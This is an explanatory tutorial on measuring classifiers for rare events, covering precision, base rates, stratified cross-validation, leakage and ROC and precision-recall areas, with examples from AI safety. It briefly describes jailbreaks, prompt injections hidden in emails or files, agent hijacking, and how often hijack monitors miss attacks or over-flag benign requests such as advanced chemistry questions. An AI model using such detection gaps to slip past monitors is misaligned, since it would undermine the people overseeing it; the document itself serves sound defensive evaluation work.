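# Evaluating classifiers for rare events: metrics and leakage-aware cross-validation

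## What is measured when a classifier looks for rare events

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into those that have a certain label and those that don't, as a spam filter does with email. AI companies use classifiers to catch the few requests to their language models that seek help with an attack. Evaluating a classifier means estimating how often it will be right and wrong once it is in use. When the label is rare, there are few cases with it to train and test on. There are also so many cases without it that even a small error rate among them can produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

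A classifier gives each case a score, and a high score means that the case resembles those with the label. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any case that scores at or above it. A case that has the label is a positive case and one that lacks it is a negative case, whether or not the classifier flags it. "Positive" does not mean good, so if the classifier is there to find requests for poisons, a request for a poison is a positive case. Lowering the threshold flags more positive cases but also more negative ones, so most measurements describe a classifier together with its threshold.

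### Three safety labels

Evaluators have to define the label before they count anything. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a broad definition of malicious prompts that covers four kinds of input to a language model. Harmful requests ask directly for restricted content. Jailbreaks try to get around the model's safety measures through role-play or another framing. Prompt injections insert instructions that displace the legitimate ones, sometimes from inside an email or document the model is reading. Extraction attacks try to draw out hidden system information. Fomin gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

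The label "hijacked agent session" is of a different kind because it describes behaviour. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to send mail or open files. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an attacker hiding instructions in an email, file or website that the agent encounters while working on a legitimate task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. A session in which the agent reads the hidden instructions but carries on with its work is a negative case.

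Results also depend on what counts as one case. CAISI tried each of five attack tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% with the repeats, because a language model's output varies from run to run. The same attack may therefore be a negative case if each attempt is counted separately but a positive case if all 25 are counted together. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors for hijacked agents and treated ten attempts at one task as a single unit, because operators deal with false alarms by the task or session, and a dataset may hold many rows for each.

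For hazardous proteins, *SafeBench-Seq* (Khan, 2025) uses 427 known toxins as positives and 427 entries from UniProt, a public protein database, as negatives. The two sets are matched for length so that a classifier cannot separate them by length alone. The negatives are non-viral entries without UniProt's toxin keyword. This rule is sensible, but the negatives could include an unannotated toxin, and flagging it would count as an error.

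### Probes

Khan's classifiers work from simple properties of a protein, such as its mix of amino acids and its electric charge. Many recent classifiers for prompts and agents are probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers, a vector, for every token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version, a linear probe that averages over tokens:

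score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the vector for token j at one chosen layer, and w is a list of weights. Training adjusts w until positive examples tend to score high and negative ones low. A further step adds a constant and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, so it can be compared with the threshold. Designs vary, and Fomin's probes use only the vector at the last token of the user's message.

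Much of the interest in probes comes from their low cost. Checking every exchange with a second language model of comparable strength could double the bill. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed while reading the prompt, so the only extra expense is the probe's own small calculation. Findings by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the probes that the company has deployed on its language model Gemini against cyber misuse. These probes have a hard task because requests for help with an attack look much like requests for help with defence. A negative case that resembles a positive one is called a hard negative.

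### The four outcomes and the basic rates

With a threshold in place, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive case** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Negative case** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

All the basic rates are fractions of these four counts. For example, in the Dalhousie University course notes *Train/validation/test splits & cross-validation*, Rudzicz trained a simple fraud detector on simulated card payments and tested it on 300 others, 13 of them fraudulent. The detector flagged one payment, which was fraudulent, so the counts are 1 true positive, 12 false negatives, no false positives and 287 true negatives.

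| Rate | Formula | Meaning | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of positive cases that get a flag | 1/13 = 7.7% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of negative cases that get a flag | 0/287 = 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 1/1 = 100% |
| Prevalence (base rate) | (TP + FN) / all cases | Share of all cases that are positive | 13/300 = 4.3% |

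A detector can have a precision of 100% and still miss twelve frauds out of thirteen, if it flags only one case and that case is a fraud.

The true positive rate is calculated only from the confusion matrix's row of positive cases, and the false positive rate only from its row of negative cases. Doubling the negative cases with more of the same kind should therefore leave both rates unchanged. Precision changes with prevalence because it combines true positives from one row with false positives from the other.

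The names vary between fields. Medical writers call the true positive rate sensitivity, and they often report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security tools for language models, calls specificity "over-defense accuracy" when every case in a dataset is benign. The false positive rate tends to get less attention than the true positive rate. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, treats the two as equally important because a detector that blocks legitimate queries disrupts the work it is meant to protect.

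### Training data, test data and cross-validation

A classifier gets its weights from training data, a collection of cases with known labels. Those same cases cannot show how well it will classify new ones. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that a program that only repeated the labels it had already seen would get a perfect score but be useless on new data. Evaluators therefore hold back some cases as test data.

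Many researchers also choose the threshold and other settings on separate validation data, so that the test data don't influence those choices. Kramár and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They also drew the validation and test prompts from different distributions, so that they would not tune the threshold on the same kind of data they used to evaluate it.

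Holding cases back hurts when positive ones are scarce, since each positive case in the test data is one fewer to train on. The usual remedy is k-fold cross-validation, which lets every case serve both purposes at different times:

1. Divide the cases into k parts of about equal size, the folds.
2. Train the classifier on all the folds but one, and test it on the fold left out.
3. Repeat with a fresh classifier until each fold has served once as the test fold.
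4. Average the k results.

Cross-validation usually uses five or ten folds, but a simple example needs only two. Suppose a set has ten cases, numbered 1 to 10, and only 9 and 10 are positive. If fold A holds cases 1 to 5 and fold B holds cases 6 to 10, both positive cases are in fold B. Stratification avoids this by dividing the positive and negative cases between the folds separately, so that each fold keeps the class ratio of the whole set as closely as possible. Fold A might then hold cases 1 to 4 and 9, and fold B cases 5 to 8 and 10.

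| Folds | Train on | Test on | Positive cases in training | Positive cases in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut down the middle | B | A | 2 | 0 |
| Cut down the middle | A | B | 0 | 2 |
| Stratified | B | A | 1 | 1 |
| Stratified | A | B | 1 | 1 |

With the plain cut, the true positive rate on fold A is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Testing on fold B is no better, because the classifier has trained without any positive cases. Shuffling the list first helps only somewhat, because the two positive cases still land in the same fold four times in nine.

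The same problem occurs in larger sets. The scikit-learn guide gives an example of 50 cases, 5 of them positive, split into three folds. Without stratification or shuffling, all 5 positive cases fall into one fold, whereas with stratification the folds get 2, 2 and 1. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that no method can spread positive cases over more folds than there are positive cases. Splitting the ten cases above into five folds would therefore leave three folds with no positive cases.

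Stratification makes the folds more alike, so the results differ less from fold to fold. The scikit-learn guide warns that when one class is rare, this narrower spread no longer reflects how uncertain the result is. Similar scores across five stratified folds are therefore weaker evidence of a reliable classifier than they appear.

### Leakage, and the two questions an evaluation must answer

Leakage occurs when a classifier is trained on information that it would not have about new cases in use, which inflates its test score. For example, if two jailbreak prompts differ only in a name, and one is in the training data while the other is in the test set, the classifier can label the second correctly just because it resembles the first.

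Near-copies of this kind are common. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a gateway that screens an AI model's tool calls for prompt injection, grouped prompts whose overlap was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduced 25,000 prompts to 21,807 groups. Stratification does not keep near-copies in the same fold, because it only balances labels. The problem also occurs outside AI safety. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers that document errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields, and found leakage in every one.

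An evaluation has to show how the classifier performs on cases unlike its training data and what its rates mean at the prevalence it will meet in use. It is easy to address one and overlook the other. The way the evaluator divides the data bears on the first, and the choice of metric bears on the second. Baygin and colleagues make the same distinction, and warn that a metric suited to rare classes cannot correct for a leaky split and that an uninformative metric stays uninformative even when the split is clean.

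Both questions come up in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes trained to spot harmful requests. A threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful. This is a discouraging partial answer to the first question. The second remains open because the number of false alarms an operator would see depends on how often people send such prompts, which cannot be measured from a test set assembled by researchers.

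Test sets usually contain a much larger share of positive cases than real traffic does. Fomin's collection is 47% malicious, and half of Khan's is toxins. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied the effect of imbalance in training. Using between 1 and 10 spam emails as positive cases, they compared probes trained with 1,750 negative cases to probes trained with equal numbers of positives and negatives. For the five best probe designs, the extra negatives raised the true positive rate by about 9 percentage points on average, at a false positive rate of 1%. Their test set, however, had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so that the imbalance in training would not skew their metrics. That is a fair choice for measuring true and false positive rates, but precision measured on such a set would describe an inbox where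 half the messages are spam.

Prevalence in actual use can be several hundred times lower. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with its AI model Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the model might be undermining users' judgment. Severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, and severe potential for distorting the user's actions in about 1 in 6,000. These figures give a realistic order of magnitude, although they are not rates of misuse and come from a classifier, which Anthropic checked against human labels.

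As a running example, suppose a chat service handles one million conversations and 1 in 1,000 is positive, for a total of 1,000 positives. A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the operator has to choose a threshold without knowing which conversations are positive.

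## Accuracy and precision when positives are rare

Suppose that at the threshold the operator has chosen, the chat service's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01. Most evaluations would count that as a good result. With 1,000 positive conversations and 999,000 negative ones, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
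| **Negative** | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, so the precision is 8.3%. A reviewer who reads the flagged conversations will see about eleven harmless ones for every real case.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is (900 + 989,010) / 1,000,000, or 98.99%. A rule that never flags anything has a higher accuracy, 99.9%, because it is wrong only about the 1,000 positives. The classifier catches 900 of those positives but raises 9,990 false alarms, so it makes 10,090 errors in total. A classifier beats the never-flag rule on accuracy only if it raises more true flags than false ones, which means a precision above 50%. Accuracy also gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm, which few operators of a safety classifier would agree with.

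Of the unflagged conversations, 99.99% are negative. This figure is high mostly because positives are rare, as 99.9% of all conversations are negative.

On a balanced test set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the same classifier at the same threshold would correctly flag 900 positives and wrongly flag 10 negatives, for a precision of 98.9%.

### The precision formula

Write π for the prevalence, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Among N cases there are πN positives, which yield πN × TPR true flags, and (1 − π)N negatives, which yield (1 − π)N × FPR false flags. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

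precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For the chat service this gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) = 8.3%.

It is often easier to think in odds. The ratio of true flags to false flags is

π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The first fraction is the odds that a conversation is positive before classification, here 1 to 999. The second is the positive likelihood ratio, here 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. A flag is therefore strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 90, but positives are so rare that the odds are still only 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

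The formula also tells the operator how low the false positive rate has to be. A precision of 50% needs equal numbers of true and false flags, so:

FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) = 0.90 × 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 0.0009

That is a false positive rate of 0.09%, about one-eleventh of the classifier's actual rate. A precision of 90% would need a rate of about 0.01%, or one false flag in 10,000 negatives. Catching all 1,000 positives would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15.3%.

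With this arithmetic, an evaluator can measure the two rates on a balanced test set and calculate the precision at any prevalence. The calculation assumes that scores within each class have the same distribution in the test data as in use, and that only the class proportions differ. In practice, the cases within each class often change along with the prevalence. Attacks may surge because someone has published a new jailbreak, and the classifier may catch a smaller share of the new attacks. Harmless traffic also changes, for example when students revise for chemistry exams.

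How much precision a classifier needs depends on how its flags are used. At 8.3% precision, the flagged conversations are about 1% of the traffic and contain 90% of the positives, which may be good enough for an operator who passes them to a second, more careful check. An operator who suspended every flagged user would punish eleven innocent users for each guilty one.

### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore prevalence when they judge what a test result means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that monitors computer networks for intruders. The paper begins with a patient who tests positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The patient's chance of being ill is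 still only about 1%, because healthy people are so numerous that false positives far outnumber true ones.

Axelsson then imagines a small network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions. If an average intrusion leaves traces in ten records, the day's log contains 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught both would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, or one false alarm a day, to reach a precision of 66%. At 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and precision would fall to about 2%. The detection rate matters much less, since catching only 70% of intrusions at the lower false positive rate would reduce precision from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

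Axelsson acknowledges that the figures for the network are assumptions, and also assumes that staff would soon stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), supports the second assumption with research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, though there were no such experiments in computer security at the time. Axelsson reads that research as suggesting that most operators will have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false, and in the running example 92% of the flags are false.

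### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Many papers report a single number that is meant to cope better with rare classes than accuracy does. Three are common:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
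- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the labels and the flags, with both coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and random flagging scores about 0.

*Mind your prevalence!*, a paper on how such metrics depend on the share of positives, writes the MCC in terms of the two rates and the prevalence. In the notation used here:

MCC = (TPR − FPR) / √( [TPR + FPR × (1 − π)/π] × [1 − FPR + (1 − TPR) × π/(1 − π)] )

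When positives are rare, the term with (1 − π)/π grows large and pulls the coefficient down. With the true positive rate fixed at 0.90 and the false positive rate at 0.01, the metrics move as follows:

| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.5% | 0.945 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 0.945 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 98.9% | 0.945 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
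| 0.1% | 8.3% | 99.0% | 0.945 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Balanced accuracy does expose the do-nothing rule, which scores 0.5. But it stays at 0.945 in every row, so it hides the large number of false flags. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.09% would raise precision at the lowest prevalence from 8% to 50%, but would raise balanced accuracy only from 0.945 to 0.950.

F1 and the MCC both fall as positives become rare, but a low score on either could come from missed positives or from false flags. A much more cautious classifier that catches only 83 of the 1,000 positives and raises 9 false flags would have an F1 of 0.15 and an MCC of 0.27, the same as the classifier that catches 900 and raises 9,990 false flags. An operator would use the two for different jobs. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If harmless conversations were the positive class, the F1 in the bottom row would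 be 0.995 instead of 0.15, but the MCC would not change.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the table of outcomes. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, objects that the MCC reflects prevalence as well as classifier quality. The objection holds for the running example, where the MCC drops from 0.89 to 0.27 although the classifier has not changed. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance metrics for medical imaging, warns that precision, accuracy and F1 all depend on prevalence, and advises readers to check that a study's prevalence matches that of the target population. It leaves the MCC out of that warning and calls it robust to class imbalance, but comparing MCCs from two datasets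 requires the same check.

Reporting the true and false positive rates with the prevalence avoids these problems, because a reader can calculate all the other numbers from those three.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or abnormal agent sessions. In test sets containing both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases. None of the eleven varied this share to measure its effect on the results. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed evaluations that did.

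Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing experiment on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. They tested on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 negative ones, of which 225 were hard negatives. Three of their detectors were simple models that did not use the text of the sessions. The first used ten behavioural features, such as session length and tool output length. The second added counts of calls to each tool, and the third was a small neural network that took the sequence of calls as input. For these three, they set each threshold at the score that 80% of the hijacked training sessions reached. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set. They ran it with two different models and kept its own decision rule.

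They calculated precision at a 2% attack rate with the formula above. The fourth column below shows precision calculated the same way for the unadjusted test set, where half the sessions are hijacked.

| Detector | Hijacked sessions flagged | Negative sessions flagged | Precision at 50% attacks | Precision at 2% attacks | Alerts per 1,000 sessions at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 79.5% | 28.4% | 74% | 5.4% | 294 |
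| Behaviour and tool counts | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence of calls | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 23.8% | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 79% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 74% | 5.4% | 324 |

The detector with behaviour and tool counts has a ROC AUC of 0.879, so a random hijacked session scores higher than a random negative one 88% of the time. At a 2% attack rate, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the prevalence in the running example, its precision would be 0.4%. The sequence detector catches the fewest attacks and has by far the best precision, as expected from Axelsson's argument. AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 catches the most attacks and ties for the lowest precision.

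Another detector, which read the full text of each session, flagged no negatives. Abbasi and colleagues don't consider this a solution, because each category of session in AgentDrift has its own template wording, which a text classifier can learn. The real rate of successful hijacks is also unknown. The researchers tested rates from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test set determined the lower limit.

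### Which negatives the test contains

The same experiment shows that a false positive rate depends on the mix of negatives. The detector with behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares, so it was 19.2% on the test set, where 27% of the negatives were hard.

At a 2% attack rate, the detector's precision is 11.7% if all the negatives are benign sessions, 7.6% with the test set's mixture and 3.9% if all of them are hard negatives. Replacing the benign sessions with hard negatives lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends as much on the negatives as on prevalence, which is a little strong for the attack rates they considered. Precision ranges from about 4% at a 1% attack rate to 31% at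 10%, a wider range than the negatives produce. But an evaluator who adjusts for prevalence and ignores the negatives could still misestimate precision by a factor of three.

The precision figures above exclude failed attacks, which also count as negatives. This detector flagged 21.8% of them. If failed attacks greatly outnumber successful ones in real traffic, as they would with a well-defended agent, they could account for many of the false alerts.

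The gap between easy and hard negatives can be much wider than threefold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical weapons in Claude's prompts and answers. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school and university subjects, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, which experts wrote at graduate level. Sharma and colleagues suggest that telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry takes more understanding of the subject than the classifiers had. Larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on both sets at the same level of protection against jailbreaks.

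Few people ask a chatbot graduate-level chemistry questions, so the problem hardly shows in ordinary traffic. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, they blocked 3.4% beyond what the model itself refused. A general chat service could reasonably rely on the figure for ordinary traffic, but a company building a tool for research chemists could not, because its users' questions are more like those in GPQA.

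If the running example's classifier kept its true positive rate of 0.90 but had the false positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers on MMLU, its precision would be 5.7%. With their false positive rate on GPQA, its precision would be 0.3%.

### Wrong labels

So far the labels have been correct. Suppose instead that the labeller of the million conversations recognises every true positive but also marks 0.5% of the negatives as positive. This labeller is careful by most standards. But 0.5% of the 999,000 negatives is 4,995, so 4,995 of the 5,995 conversations labelled positive, or 83%, are errors.

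A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 1,000 true positives, but its true positive rate measured against these labels would be 17%. The running example's classifier, whose real rate is 90%, would appear to catch 16% if its mistakes were unrelated to the labeller's. They may well be related, because both can misjudge a conversation for the same reason. If the classifier flagged half of the mislabelled conversations, its apparent true positive rate would be 57% and its apparent precision would be 31%, nearly four times the real precision. Foody finds the same pattern in simulations, where unrelated errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is and strongly related ones make it look better. In one simulation, a classifier no better than a coin toss had a fairly high MCC when measured against labels with 30% related errors.

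Labellers make fewer mistakes in the other direction, marking positives as negatives, but these can still matter. If the labeller overlooked 100 of the 1,000 positives, the classifier would flag about 90 of them, and the evaluator would count those as false alarms. They would add little to the 9,990 real false alarms. But a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.01% raises only about 100 false alarms, so 90 more would almost double its measured rate.

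Pinterest has to deal with this problem when it estimates how many views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system in which a language model labels a sample of posts every day. If the labeller has recall r and false positive rate f, the measured prevalence is:

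measured prevalence = r × π + f × (1 − π)

With a true prevalence of 0.1% and f also at 0.1%, about half of the measured positives are false. The labeller's recall matters much less, so Pinterest tunes its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false positives. The equation can also run backwards, a method called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

In the example with 5,995 labelled positives, the measured prevalence is 0.5995%, and the correction recovers the true 0.1% if f is exactly 0.5%. An estimate of 0.55% for f would give 0.05%, and an estimate of 0.6% would give slightly less than zero. The correction therefore works only if someone has measured the labeller's false positive rate very precisely, which takes a large number of carefully checked negatives. Dobi and colleagues keep the prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential, so we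 can't tell from their paper how large the effect is in practice. They report that the labeller's false positives are mostly borderline posts, close to what the policy forbids, and rarely innocent ones. A classifier for the same policy would probably flag many of them too.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers even rarer labels. It estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly when events are this rare, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The post gives no error rate for its detection system. A system that wrongly marked one message in 10,000 would produce the 0.01% figure even if there were no real cases.

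People's error rates also shift with prevalence, which makes them hard to correct for. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people looked for blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell, in images. People missed more blast cells and raised fewer false alarms when 20% of the reference images showed blast cells than when 50% did. At 50%, their errors were split much more evenly between misses and false alarms. Even 20% is far above the prevalence of most safety labels, so the experiment doesn't show how people do at 0.1%. But it is a reason not to assume that error rates measured on a balanced batch will hold when the same people label real traffic.

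The cheapest remedy is to check the labelled positives again, since there are few of them. In the example above, a second labeller with the same 0.5% error rate would have to read 5,995 conversations instead of a million. If the two labellers' mistakes were unrelated, only about 25 of the 4,995 false positives would remain. Many more would remain in borderline cases like Pinterest's, because the second labeller would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

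## What the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves show

The true positive rate, the false positive rate and precision describe a classifier at one threshold. Researchers who compare classifiers often don't know which threshold an operator will choose, so they calculate these metrics at every threshold and plot them. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (another name for the true positive rate). Many papers then report only the area under one of these curves, ROC AUC or PR AUC, which is between 0 and 1.

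### Drawing both curves from ten cases

Suppose a classifier has scored ten prompts, four of them positive and six negative. Sort them by score, start with a threshold above the highest score, and lower it past one prompt at a time:

| Threshold | Prompt at that score | True flags | False flags | True positive rate (recall) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Positive | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
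| 0.90 | Negative | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | Positive | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | Positive | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | Negative | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | Negative | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | Positive | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | Negative | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | Negative | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | Negative | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

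The ROC curve starts at (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing. Each positive prompt moves it up by a quarter and each negative prompt moves it right by a sixth, until it reaches (1, 1), where the classifier flags everything. The area under the curve divides into six vertical strips, one for each negative. The height of a strip is the share of positives that score above that negative, so the heights are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. The area is their average, 0.79.

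ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. In an example with 4 positives and 6 negatives, the positive scores higher in 19 of the 24 possible pairs and there are no ties, so the AUC is about 0.79. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The precision-recall curve moves right only when the threshold passes a positive prompt, and it jumps up and down on the way. The usual measure of its area is average precision:

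average precision = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Here Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall at the k-th threshold, counting down from the highest score. In the example, each positive adds 0.25 to recall, so the result is the average of the precisions at the four positives: (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.75.

Not all software calculates PR AUC in this way, and the difference can be large when many cases have the same score. Suppose a classifier identifies 100 of the chat service's 1,000 positives with no false positives and gives all other conversations the same score. Its curve has two points, a recall of 10% at a precision of 100% and a recall of 100% at a precision of 0.1%. Average precision is 0.10. Joining the points with a straight line gives an area of 0.55, but the classifier can't achieve the precisions along that line. If an operator reviewed the tied conversations in random order, precision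 would fall to about 1% by the time they found ten more positives.

*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten tools, run on the output of one classifier of immune cells, gave six different PR AUCs, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest with 13 teams, one team came first by some calculations of PR AUC and last by others. Most of the tools agreed on ROC AUC. Scikit-learn offers both average precision and the straight-line method, so naming the library doesn't identify the method used. The disagreement is likely to affect PR AUCs for language models that grade cases from 1 to 5, because such grades produce many ties.

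### How the two areas respond to more negatives

The ten prompts have a prevalence of 40%. Two simple ways of making positives rarer have opposite effects on the two areas.

| Test set | Positives | Negatives | ROC AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Ten copies of every negative | 4 | 60 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 54 very easy negatives added | 4 | 60 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

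With ten copies of every negative, there are ten times as many positive-negative pairs, and the positive scores higher in ten times as many of them, 190 out of 240. ROC AUC can't change, because the true positive rate and false positive rate are each calculated within one class. Precision falls because each false positive becomes ten.

The easy negatives in the last row score below every other prompt, including all four positives, so ROC AUC rises to 235/240. Average precision stays the same because none of the new negatives scores above a positive.

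In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) took 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then used 99 copies of each negative to lower prevalence from 50% to 1%. ROC AUC stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

An average precision of 0.354 is far higher than random scoring would achieve. A random scorer flags the same share of positives as of negatives at any threshold, so its precision equals the prevalence at every level of recall, and so does the area under its curve. That area is 0.01 at 1% prevalence and 0.001 for the chat service. In small samples the expected value is slightly higher (0.011 in Baygin and colleagues' larger set), because a positive that lands at the top of the list by chance raises average precision more than one that lands low reduces it. A PR AUC is therefore almost impossible to interpret without a stated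 prevalence.

### Two classifiers with the same ROC AUC

Suppose classifier A has a ROC curve that runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6) to (1, 1). It scores 60% of positives above every negative and ranks the remaining positives randomly among the negatives. Classifier B's curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1) to (1, 1). It scores 60% of negatives below every positive and ranks the remaining negatives randomly among the positives.

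The area under A is the average of 0.6 and 1, which is 0.80. The area under B is also 0.80, the sum of a triangle with area 0.20 and a rectangle with area 0.60. The table shows how A and B would do on the chat service's million conversations, of which 1,000 are positive.

| False positive rate | Positives found by A | Positives found by B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60.0% | 0.25% | 37.5% | 0.25% |
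| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% | 0.64% | 0.25% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% | 0.19% | 0.25% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, A finds 24 times as many positives as B. B finds more positives than A only when the false positive rate exceeds about 29%, which would mean more than 285,000 false flags. A reviewer would therefore prefer A. B would be useful as a first filter, since it can clear 60% of the harmless traffic without missing a positive and leave the rest to a better classifier.

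PR AUC easily separates A from B, at 0.60 against 0.0025 when prevalence is 0.1%. It would also separate them on a balanced test set, at 0.86 against 0.71, so its advantage here comes from the weight it gives to the top of the ranking and doesn't depend on positives being rare.

### The dispute over which area to report

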